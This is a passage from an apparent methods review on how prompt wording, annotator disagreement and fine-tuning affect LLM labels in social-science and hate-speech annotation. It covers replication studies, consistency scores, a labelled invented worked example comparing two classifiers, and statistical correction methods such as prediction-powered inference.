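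The approximation also assumes that h₀ and h₁ are close. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between them rose from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, where the terms the expansion leaves out may be large. The formula is then no longer a strict limit on the real change.

Liu and Chu interpret the growing distance as a sign that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they trained brought pictures of the same class together. But they rescaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, and evidently did not rescale the language models' vectors. Some of the apparent difference may come from the language models' vectors having larger values in later layers.

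In a more direct test, researchers replaced the hidden state from one prompt with the one from its paraphrase and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5 4B on ARC science questions, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 with the replacement a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 at three quarters. The replacement reduced the difference in all 11 models, which have up to 4 billion weights. This is good evidence that hidden states carry the effect of wording, but weaker evidence for the formula, because copying part of one run into another should make their outputs more alike under almost any theory.

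Liu and Chu also combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, and measured how much of the variation in the next token's raw score the template and the question each explained. The template explained more in all but the two smallest GPT-2 models.

The template can account for a lot of the variation in the scores without changing which answer the model chooses. Some of the templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option. The word "Answer:" makes it more likely that an option letter will come next. If it raises the scores of A, B, C and D by the same amount, the highest-scoring letter stays the same.

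To change the model's label, a rewording has to shift the log probabilities by more than the margin between that label and the next most probable one. With two labels, the margin is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the preferred label. It is about 1.0 when p is 0.73 and 4.6 when p is 0.99, so a rewording that shifts the margin by 1.5 towards the other label would change the answer in the first case but not the second.

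Fine-tuning on clear examples pushes p towards 1, so it could make labels more stable even if hidden states remained just as sensitive to wording. None of these studies tested this by comparing margins before and after training. The benefit should be smaller for contested texts. If six out of ten annotators call a certain kind of message angry and training includes all their labels, the loss is lowest when the model gives "angry" a probability of 0.6. The margin is only about 0.4, so even a small shift can reverse the label.

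## Replications of real annotation work on contested texts

If a label is easiest to reverse when its margin is small, rewording a prompt should matter most on texts that also divide people. Researchers can test this on labelling tasks from real studies, such as finding hate speech in social media posts or moral language in political speeches.

The tasks below, unlike opinion surveys given to models, ask for a judgement about a supplied text, and nearly all have a fixed set of labels. The evidence therefore can't show whether judgements are less stable than facts. Most of the models had no training on the task, and only one comparison, on hate speech, involves changing a model's weights.

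### Fourteen political science studies

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated a yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published studies. Thirteen appeared in leading political science journals between 2018 and 2025. The other, on whether speakers at the United Nations treat climate change as a security threat, is a deliberately hard case because even specialists struggle to define the concept.

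The replications used 100 texts drawn at random from each study. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled them using a codebook, which defines a concept and gives rules for applying it. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, labelled the same texts with the same codebooks. They did not practise together or discuss difficult cases, since that would have given them information the models lacked. In addition, 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one study.

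The main measure is Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected score similar to κ:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often two labels for the same text differ, and D_e is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole set would differ. Agreement among the three coders varied widely across the 14 concepts, six of which are shown here.

| Concept | Pairs of coders that agreed | α |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.87 |
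| Taxes | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| Moral rhetoric | 84.7% | 0.46 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 64.0% | 0.27 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53.3% | −0.02 |

Alpha is low for commercial issues despite 90% agreement because few of the texts mention them. For emotive rhetoric, the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict.

In the seven studies where alpha between coders was above 0.4, it averaged 0.61 between coders and 0.47 to 0.64 between a model and a coder, excluding Mistral 7B, which did worse. In the other seven, it averaged 0.28 between coders and 0.29 to 0.44 between a model and a coder. A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other if its labels are close to the majority's and each person disagrees with the majority on different texts. Crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did.

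These figures compare models with careful readers who had not trained together, and a coding team that had would probably agree more. GPT-5.5 helped draft the codebooks and was also one of the models tested, which might favour the models. However, the main findings held for three further studies with codebooks written by experts.

### The same texts divide people and models

For each text, Nakamura and colleagues calculated 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that answered yes. This is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen models give different labels. In the seven more reliable studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three coders agreed and 0.250 on texts where they split. In the less reliable studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

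The models seem to disagree on texts that specialists also find hard, so lack of expertise may not explain the disagreement. For two of the studies, five specialists labelled 20 texts each, half chosen because the models agreed on them most and half because they agreed on them least. In this small sample, pairs of specialists agreed 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt by dividing it into six components: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, classification rules, standard label wording, a description of the paper and its data, and an instruction to reason step by step. Including or omitting each component gives 2⁶ = 64 prompts, which they ran on seven open models. The table again shows 2p(1 − p), but p is now the share of the 64 prompts under which the model answered yes.

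| Model | More reliable studies: coders agree | More reliable studies: coders split | Less reliable studies: coders agree | Less reliable studies: coders split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.037 | 0.135 | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.041 | 0.165 | 0.055 | 0.177 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.053 | 0.161 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.058 | 0.157 | 0.071 | 0.132 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.072 | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.196 |
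| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.181 | 0.108 | 0.235 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.190 |

In six of the seven models, the choice of prompt affected the labels significantly more on texts the coders disagreed about. Mistral 7B was the exception. Even when all three coders agreed on a text, two prompts had about a one in five chance of producing different labels from Mistral.

Contested texts are a minority, however, so they don't account for all the disagreement between prompts. The coders' pairwise agreement implies that they split on about 19% of the texts in the more reliable studies and 37% in the less reliable ones. Weighting the table by these shares shows that, in the more reliable studies, between 51% (GPT-OSS) and 82% (Mistral) of the disagreement arose on texts that the coders had labelled unanimously. In the less reliable studies, the range was 34% to 66%.

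Some of those unanimous texts may still be contestable. If 70% of careful readers would answer yes for a text, three chosen at random will all give the same answer 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³).

The 64 prompts also differ in how much information they give the model, so they are not a set of paraphrases. A prompt without the classification rules is vaguer, and the label for a borderline text may depend on a missing rule. In that case, it is reasonable for the model to change its label, because the instructions are different.

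Random variation followed a similar but weaker pattern. When Nakamura and colleagues ran one prompt ten times with random sampling, GPT-OSS changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts the coders disagreed on and 11% of the rest. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B also changed their labels significantly more often on the disputed texts, but the other four models did not.

### Clearer rules

Explicit classification rules increased agreement with the coders by about 3.1 percentage points on average, the most of the six prompt components. Standard label wording added 1.6 points, and giving the model a role added 1.3. The other three each added about 0.6 points or less.

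Rewriting a whole codebook had a much larger effect in the one study where Nakamura and colleagues tried it. The task was to decide whether a passage about an international crisis concerned the adversary's domestic politics. The new codebook had clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for passages with mixed content. The coders' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the coders.

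The coders had revised the codebook themselves, so some of their improvement may come from having thought about the hard cases together. The models had no such advantage, and most of the recent ones improved too. But Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the new codebook, perhaps because its longer instructions were too complex for them.

### Prompt stability scores

Researchers often have no human labels to show which texts are contested. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, propose a check that doesn't need them. Their prompt stability score is Krippendorff's alpha with prompts in place of human coders. For the earlier example of five texts and three wordings, D_o is 0.40 and D_e is 0.53, so the score is 0.25.

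The researcher supplies a prompt, and a separate model called PEGASUS paraphrases it. The annotating model then labels the same texts with every version, while the part of the prompt that specifies the answer format stays the same. PEGASUS has a temperature setting that controls how much the paraphrases differ from the original. Barrie and colleagues made ten versions at each of 25 temperatures and scored each temperature separately. High temperatures can garble the instruction, so the scores at low temperatures are the best guide to the effect of ordinary rewording. A second score measures random variation across 30 runs of the original prompt.

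One study tested GPT-3.5 on 12 labelling tasks from six datasets and scored how consistent its labels were. As a rough guide, it used a score of 0.8, a common benchmark for human coders. Most labels were highly repeatable when the prompt stayed the same. When the prompt was reworded, the score for seven of the tasks fell quickly below 0.8 or fluctuated widely at fairly low temperatures. These included classifying the tone of news articles and tweeters' stance towards Donald Trump.

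A low score can come from vague instructions, uninformative texts, a loosely defined concept, a weak model or badly formatted answers. When GPT-3.5 sorted survey responses by the issue people considered most important, discarding answers in the wrong format greatly improved the score. The same step did little to improve the score on a task that asked how people would vote, based on short profiles that left out their party and ideology. The profiles probably contained too little information for a stable answer.

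The choice of model also matters. As the rewordings became more varied, the score on party manifestos fell much faster for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-4o.

A high score is easier to achieve with ratings than with yes-or-no labels. Barrie and colleagues use squared distances for ratings from 1 to 10, so a change from 6 to 7 counts as 1 and a change from 2 to 9 counts as 49. Scores for ratings and yes-or-no labels are therefore not directly comparable. The same problem affected Liu's ratings of political statements.

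### Hateful comments in Bangla

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* provides stronger evidence that some instability comes from the model. Three graduate students chose among six labels for each of 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, and the majority vote became the reference label. The table shows each model's agreement (κ) with those labels on comments about gender, under four kinds of prompt that all told the model it was a female annotator.

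| Model | Simple instruction | Several sentences with a goal | Bullet points | Instructions with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

With the simple instruction, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the reference labels about equally well. With detailed instructions and examples, o1's agreement barely changed, while Gemini's fell by about 0.5 (κ). Both models labelled the same comments, so ambiguity in the comments alone can't explain the difference.

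*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* reports a "mismatch" rate, which is how often a label changes when the prompt describes the annotator as "Not Female" instead of "Female". It does not measure the effect of rewording. The paper's text gives rates above 26% for three models, but the detailed results show a rate that high only for Mixtral with the simplest prompt. The highest rates for the other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, were 22% and 14%.

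The study treats any such change as bias. This is debatable, because the prompt asks the model to take on an identity, and people with different identities can reasonably disagree about what is hateful. A company that wants one consistent moderation policy would still have reason to avoid a model whose labels shift this way.

Overlapping labels may have added to the instability. The six labels include both "Offensive" and "Harmful", and the researchers deliberately chose categories that are hard to separate. In another test with six small models, cutting the labels from five to two lowered the mismatch rate for every model, although having fewer labels makes a change less likely even when they don't overlap.

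### Fine-tuned and prompted hate-speech classifiers

In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) compared a prompted hate-speech classifier with a fine-tuned version of the same model. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on more than 600,000 examples from 36 English datasets, and gave both versions identical prompts. Across the 15 classification tasks in the test, the average F1 score (out of 100) was 52.4 before fine-tuning and 71.0 after it. GPT-5 mini, a general commercial model, averaged 58.6.

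Most of this gain depended on training with examples from the dataset being tested. When Edman and colleagues left those examples out, the average was only 58.0. The difference was largest for the second task in the HatEval dataset, which partly involves judging whether a hateful post has a specific target. The score on that task was 33.3 without training, 29.3 after training on the other datasets and 80.0 when training included HatEval's own examples.

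The prompts contained no definitions or annotation guidelines, so training probably taught the model where each team of annotators had set the boundaries between categories. A fine-tuned classifier may therefore look accurate on a subjective task because it has learned one team's conventions, which another team might not share.

Edman and colleagues expect the prompt's wording to matter little after training, but they did not test this. The Llama model that lost 58 points on new templates in Meng and colleagues' experiment is a reason to do so. The fine-tuned hate-speech model generally classified non-English texts less well than the original model.

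*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) recommends a similar sequence for political science, in which researchers first measure how well a model applies a real codebook without training, then analyse its errors and fine-tune it if necessary. Nakamura and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can struggle with codebooks that give complex concepts their own definitions.

### When different labels change a study's conclusion

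Changed labels matter most to a researcher when they change the result of a study. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 37 annotation tasks, 18 models and 2,361 hypotheses. A hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran a statistical test with human labels and repeated it with labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted the result from a model's labels as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a significant difference that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

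The overall error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels:

overall error = (false positives + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
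| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion almost a third of the time. Results near the usual significance threshold were especially unreliable. Some of these reversals would probably occur with a different set of human labels too, since a small change can move a borderline result across the threshold.

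A dishonest researcher could do much more damage. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With 18 models and at least five prompts per task, the researcher could choose from at least 90 combinations, so this figure reflects the choice of model as well as the wording of the prompt.

Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt design accounts for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their statistical model explains. Wording could still matter, because the model includes only whether a prompt has examples and how detailed it is, and estimates only the average effect of these features on the error rate. Two equally detailed paraphrases could lead to opposite conclusions in many studies without affecting that figure.

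Baumann and colleagues found no significant relationship between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This seems to conflict with Nakamura and colleagues' results, but the studies made different comparisons. Baumann and colleagues compared whole tasks, many of which excluded texts on which annotators had disagreed, while Nakamura and colleagues compared texts within studies. The finding therefore does not rule out a link between human disagreement and unstable labels, but it shows that models can cause serious errors even when few contested texts remain.

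### Ambiguous texts and faulty models

*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) treats a model as less trustworthy when small changes to a prompt cause large changes in its labels. Nakamura and colleagues instead interpret much of the disagreement as a sign that the text or the coding rule is ambiguous, and each explanation fits some of the evidence.

The revised codebook is the best support for the ambiguity explanation. If unclear rules cause the disagreement, clarifying them should increase agreement for both people and models, and for most recent models it did. Mistral 7B got worse when the rules became clearer, probably because it has trouble following instructions.

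Comparing models on the same texts can also reveal a faulty model. Gemini's drop on the Bangla comments is hard to attribute to the comments themselves, because o1 barely changed on them. Mistral's labels depended on the prompt as much for texts that the coders agreed on as for texts they disagreed on, so ambiguity does not easily explain that dependence.

In Baumann and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's labels produced false positives for 26% of the hypotheses without a difference between groups, compared with 8% for random labels. The model's errors must often have been more common in one group of texts than in the other, which can create a difference that the human labels don't show. Merely guessing on ambiguous texts would tend to hide differences, as random labels do.

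A more direct test would use true paraphrases of the prompt, run each one several times and collect labels from many people for each text. If ambiguity causes the changes, a text that 60% of people call hateful should receive that label under roughly 60% of the wordings, or at least under more of them than a text that only 20% of people call hateful. If the changes come from a faulty model, the share of people who call a text hateful and the share of wordings that produce that label should be largely unrelated. Nakamura and colleagues came closest to this design, but they had only three coders per text, and their prompts differed in content as well as wording.

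## How to evaluate a classifier when people disagree about the labels

If people disagree about whether a post is hateful, a classifier can't match all of them, so a researcher has to decide what the label should represent before measuring how good the classifier is. The procedure below is for judgements with a fixed set of labels. It works for both prompted models with unchanged weights and fine-tuned models, so a researcher can use it to choose between them.

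### What the label should represent

Suppose two out of three coders call a post hateful. A researcher who wants the majority label needs the classifier to answer "hateful". A researcher who studies how much people disagree needs an estimate closer to "two-thirds of people would call this hateful". A platform that wants to protect a particular community may need the answer that community's members would give, even if most other people would disagree.

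The choice of annotators can change the result in any of these cases. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from people inside and outside the group a text targeted. Outsiders gave higher ratings than insiders to texts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to texts about Asian people. A researcher who has only outsiders' labels can't correct for this by making the classifier stricter or more lenient for every text. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) proposes duplicating labels from under-represented groups in the training data until the mix of annotators matches the population of interest.

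Members of the same group also disagree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that comparing insiders with outsiders hides the range of views within a community, for instance about slurs that some members have reclaimed. A researcher who wants to test a classifier against one group's judgement still has to choose between the group's majority view and its spread of views.

For subjective tasks, *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) defines the correct label as the one that a specified adjudication procedure would assign. This gives the evaluation a definite target, but a classifier's agreement with those labels can't show whether the procedure captures hatefulness itself.

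### Stable labels from one team's habits

A fine-tuned classifier can be consistent because it has learned how one set of annotators labels texts. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All of them could read the same definitions, but each used one of five versions of the annotation screen, which differed in whether the two questions appeared together and which came first. The share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the versions. They note that survey respondents are also sensitive to how questions are worded and ordered, and more so for opinions than for facts.

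The researchers then fine-tuned BERT models on the labels from each version of the screen. On new tweets, agreement (α) between models trained on different versions ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech and from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language. Such classifiers normally take no instruction, so rewording one can't change their output, but they still disagreed with one another. Some of the disagreement may come from random differences between training runs. The models did no better on test labels from their own version of the screen than on labels from the others, so they had not simply learned the quirks of one screen.

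Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence in *Beyond Demographics* that models learn the habits of individual annotators. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person would label a text. The data covered five tasks, including offensiveness and politeness, with about 147,000 labels from 2,614 people. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education to the input improved predictions on new texts, but adding an arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved them much more. Neither helped much for people who weren't in the training data, so the model had learned almost nothing about how people's backgrounds relate to their labels.

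Two companies could therefore each train a classifier on labels from a different team, find that rewording barely affects either one, and still get different decisions about the same posts. A consistency test can't show which classifier is right, or whether either is. The test set should include labels from people who did not label the training data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) made a similar recommendation after finding that models often failed to generalise to new annotators.

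### Choosing the prompts

The researcher should choose the test wordings before seeing any results. Baumann and colleagues show that a researcher who chose among their models and prompts after seeing the results could have hidden 98.1% of the real differences between groups and reversed the direction of 68.3% of them. They recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tested. Choi likewise fixed the set of paraphrases before the evaluation.

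A test with more wordings can find more unstable texts. If one wording in ten would change a text's label, a test with five wordings will miss the problem 59% of the time (0.9⁵), while a test with 30 will miss it 4% of the time. The share of texts that change label at least once therefore tends to rise as a researcher adds wordings, and it means little unless the report also gives the number of wordings. Errica and colleagues found that using more than 30 wordings made no significant difference to their results.

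The wordings used to test a fine-tuned model should not include its training instruction. The model may do unusually well with that exact wording, as Choi's product-search classifier did, and other users may phrase the task differently. Models instruction-tuned on many tasks also need this test. Sadrieh cites evidence that instruction-tuned models still do worse with valid phrasings not used in training.

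The test also needs prompts whose meaning does change, since a model can do well without following its instruction, as with Webson and Pavlick's misleading templates. The researcher can add a rule, such as the earlier one that quoted slurs don't count as hateful, and have the coders relabel the posts under it. A good classifier should change its answers where the coders change theirs. To allow for ordinary instability, the researcher should also count changes on posts the rule doesn't affect.

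Researchers should use the same method to turn the model's output into a label for every prompt and every model, and they should describe that method in the report. A different method can change the result, as it did in Choi's product-search test. If a model sometimes gives no valid label, the researcher can count "no valid answer" as an extra label, as Errica and colleagues do. Dropping those cases could remove the texts on which the prompt's wording matters most. Running each prompt twice shows how much of the variation is random.

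### Two classifiers compared

The numbers in this example are invented. Three coders label 200 posts as hateful or not hateful, and two models label the same posts under five wordings of the prompt. The "tuned" model has been fine-tuned on posts that another team labelled using a different instruction, while the "untuned" model has had no training on the task.

The table groups the posts by how many coders labeled them hateful. The last two columns show how many posts in each group a model labeled hateful under 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 wordings. For example, all three coders labeled 30 posts hateful, and the tuned model labeled 29 of them hateful under all five wordings and the other under four.

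| Coders who said "hateful" | Posts | Tuned: 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 wordings | Untuned: 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 30 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 1 / 29 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 6 / 24 |
| 2 of 3 | 20 | 3 / 1 / 0 / 0 / 1 / 15 | 0 / 2 / 2 / 6 / 6 / 4 |
| 1 of 3 | 30 | 21 / 2 / 0 / 0 / 1 / 6 | 8 / 8 / 8 / 4 / 2 / 0 |
| 0 of 3 | 120 | 115 / 2 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 3 | 104 / 12 / 4 / 0 / 0 / 0 |

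Measured against the coders' majority label, the tuned model's accuracy is 93.0% under one wording and 92.5% under each of the other four. The untuned model's accuracies under the five wordings are 91.0%, 90.0%, 90.0%, 89.5% and 88.5%. The standard deviation across wordings is only 0.2 percentage points for the tuned model and 0.9 for the untuned model.

The labels of individual posts give a different picture. The tuned model changes its label at least once on 8 posts, and the untuned model on 60. When four wordings give one label and the fifth gives another, 6 of the 10 pairs agree. When the split is three to two, 4 of the 10 agree. The untuned model has 140 posts with no change, 36 with a four-to-one split and 24 with a three-to-two split, so its pairwise consistency is

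(140 × 1 + 36 × 0.6 + 24 × 0.4) / 200 = 0.856

The tuned model scores (192 + 8 × 0.6) / 200 = 0.984.

Most posts are harmless, so these figures need correcting for chance agreement. The untuned model answers "hateful" 27.6% of the time, which gives a chance agreement of 0.276² + 0.724² ≈ 0.600 and a κ of (0.856 − 0.600) / (1 − 0.600) = 0.64. The same calculation gives a κ of 0.96 for the tuned model. The three coders agree on 83.3% of pairs, and their κ is 0.57.

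The 0.96 measures the tuned model's agreement with itself, while the 0.57 measures agreement among three different people, so the two figures don't show that the model is more reliable than people. A fairer comparison is between a model's labels and those of an individual coder, which gives an average κ of 0.70 for the tuned model and 0.66 for the untuned one. Both are higher than the agreement between coders, and they are close together despite the large difference in the models' consistency.

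| Measure | Tuned | Untuned |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy with one wording | 92.6% | 89.8% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Posts that change label at least once | 8 | 60 |
| κ between wordings | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| κ with an individual coder | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over the wordings | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| Average distance from the coders' split | 0.115 | 0.077 |
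| Split posts that change label at least once | 5 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Correct changes under a new rule | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The tuned model is the better choice for someone who wants the majority label and will use only one prompt. If the user can run all five wordings and take the most common answer, the untuned model does better, because its errors tend to occur under different wordings and the vote removes many of them. The tuned model gives the same wrong answer under every wording for 12 posts, including nine that it calls hateful although most coders disagreed. Voting can't correct those errors, and a consistency test can't reveal them. With real models, the gain from voting may be smaller, because an untuned model can also make the same mistake under every wording.

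The untuned model is also better for estimating how divided people are. The "distance" row compares, for each post, the share of wordings that produced the label "hateful" with the share of coders who chose it. If two of three coders chose "hateful" and three of five wordings produced it, the distance is 0.67 − 0.60, or about 0.07. A fine-tuned model can do better if it is built for this purpose. Orlikowski and colleagues found that models given the identity of the annotator whose label they had to predict reflected disagreement better than models given only the text.

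Instability in a model's labels is useful for finding posts that need human review. The untuned model changed its label on 38 of the 50 posts on which the coders disagreed, while the tuned model did so on only 5.

The last row shows the test of the new rule about quoted slurs, which should change 12 posts from hateful to not hateful. Both models labeled all 12 hateful before the change. The untuned model changes its label on 10 of them, but also on 26 (14%) of the other 188 posts, which is about how often two wordings produce different labels anyway. The tuned model changes its label on 2 of the 12 and 3 of the others. It is this stable partly because the instruction has little effect on its labels, so a platform that often changes its policy would have to retrain it each time.

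### Human labels influenced by a model

All these comparisons assume that the coders worked independently of the models. To save time, a researcher might instead show people the model's labels and ask them to correct mistakes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations of texts from community conversations in New York and Boston. The New York codebook had 20 labels for themes such as reasons for being vaccinated.

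Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. Other groups saw suggestions from GPT-4 as plain text, as text identified as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted. The group without help chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had assigned to the New York quotations. The groups that saw suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format.

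The suggestions made the models look much more accurate. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from the unassisted group and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons, so the improvement came entirely from changes in the human labels.

The content of the dataset changed too. Annotators applied the label for people who based their vaccination decision on data to 4 quotations without assistance and to 19 with GPT-4's text suggestions. A researcher could have concluded that this motive was common or rare, depending on which set of labels they used.

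The unassisted labels aren't necessarily better, because some of the suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked. But the assisted labels can't serve as independent evidence of the model's accuracy. High agreement among the annotators wouldn't make them independent, because suggestions also make people agree with each other. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators also chose was 8% without help and 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted. Annotators who saw the suggestions also took longer on average, although they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

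Schroeder and colleagues tested crowd workers on a deliberately difficult task, and experts might be less swayed by a model's suggestions. Even so, an evaluator can easily avoid this influence by collecting the human labels before anyone sees the model's.

### Correcting an estimate with labelled texts

A researcher often wants to know how common hateful posts are, or whether one group writes more of them than another, and has no need for the correct label of each post. For such questions, a small set of human labels can correct the errors of a model that has labelled a much larger set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic formula for an average:

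estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ ( f(xᵢ) − yᵢ )

Here f is the model's label, coded as 1 for hateful and 0 for not hateful, and y is the human label. The first sum covers N posts that only the model has labelled, and the second covers n posts that people have labelled too. The second term is the model's average error, which the formula subtracts from its overall result. The 95% confidence interval is

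estimate ± 1.96 × √( σ²(f − y) / n + σ²(f) / N )

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets.

To continue the invented example, suppose the 200 posts are a random sample from a large collection. The tuned model, using its most accurate prompt wording, labels another 20,000 posts and marks 30% of them as hateful. Among the 200, it labels 56 as hateful, while the coders' majority labels 50. The model overestimates the hateful share by 6/200, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 27%.

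| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 30% | ± 0.6 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 25% | ± 6.0 points |
| Model labels with correction | 27% | ± 3.7 points |

The first interval is narrow because it doesn't account for the model's errors. The corrected interval does, and is still much narrower than the one from human labels alone. Coders would have to label more than 500 posts to get the same precision without the model.

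The width of the corrected interval depends mainly on how often the model is wrong, not on how stable it is. A majority vote over the untuned model's answers to the five wordings makes 10 errors in the 200 posts, while the tuned model makes 14 with this wording. The vote would therefore give a slightly narrower interval, about ± 3.2 points. If a model is very inaccurate, the basic method can give a wider interval than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by using the data to decide how much weight to give the model's labels.

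The human labels used for the correction must be separate from those used for training. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on the 200 posts and then measures its errors on the same posts, they will look too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls this "double-dipping" and shows with housing price data that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. Choosing the prompt that works best on the 200 posts breaks the same rule because the formula assumes that the model's labels don't depend on the human ones. The example above does this by using the tuned model's best wording. It makes little difference there because the wordings are almost equally accurate, but the researcher should have chosen one in advance.

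Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, use the same idea in a method for regressions, called design-based supervised learning. It replaces each label with a corrected value:

ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × ( yᵢ − gᵢ )

g is a prediction of the expert's label, based on the model's label and other information about the text. R is 1 if an expert has labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher would select the text for expert labelling. If an expert labels one post in 100 and gives a label of 0 to a post with a prediction of 0.9, its corrected value is 0.9 + 100 × (0 − 0.9) = −89.1. This makes no sense as a label, but the post also represents about 99 unlabelled posts, and the corrected values are right on average.

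The method divides the expert labels into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so no label is used to train the model that predicts it. The researcher can also give some texts a higher probability of expert labelling than others, as long as every probability is known and none is zero. For example, the researcher could send the experts more of the posts whose labels change between wordings of the prompt.

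Egami and colleagues show why even an accurate classifier needs correcting. In a simulated regression with 90% accurate labels, 95% confidence intervals computed without accounting for the errors contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also used a language model, Flan-UL2, to estimate how common certain labels were in real datasets of about 500 texts, and used 100 expert labels to correct the estimates.

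| Task | Accuracy of the model | Average bias without correction | Intervals containing the true value: uncorrected | Intervals containing the true value: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 points | 0.6% | 96.2% |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 points | 67.2% | 94.0% |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 points | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 9.8 points | 17.4% | 94.1% |

The correction nearly eliminated the bias in all four cases, but a poor classifier's corrected labels added little information to the expert labels. For toxicity, the typical error was 5.0 points with the 100 expert labels alone and 4.9 points with the corrected model labels. For misinformation, where the model was more accurate, using the corrected labels reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points.

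Baumann and colleagues tested such corrections on their social science hypotheses. The corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model gave a false positive rate of about 10%, while combining human and model labels without a correction gave 30% to 40%. A researcher who mainly wants to avoid false positives may therefore do best with a modest number of human labels and no classifier.

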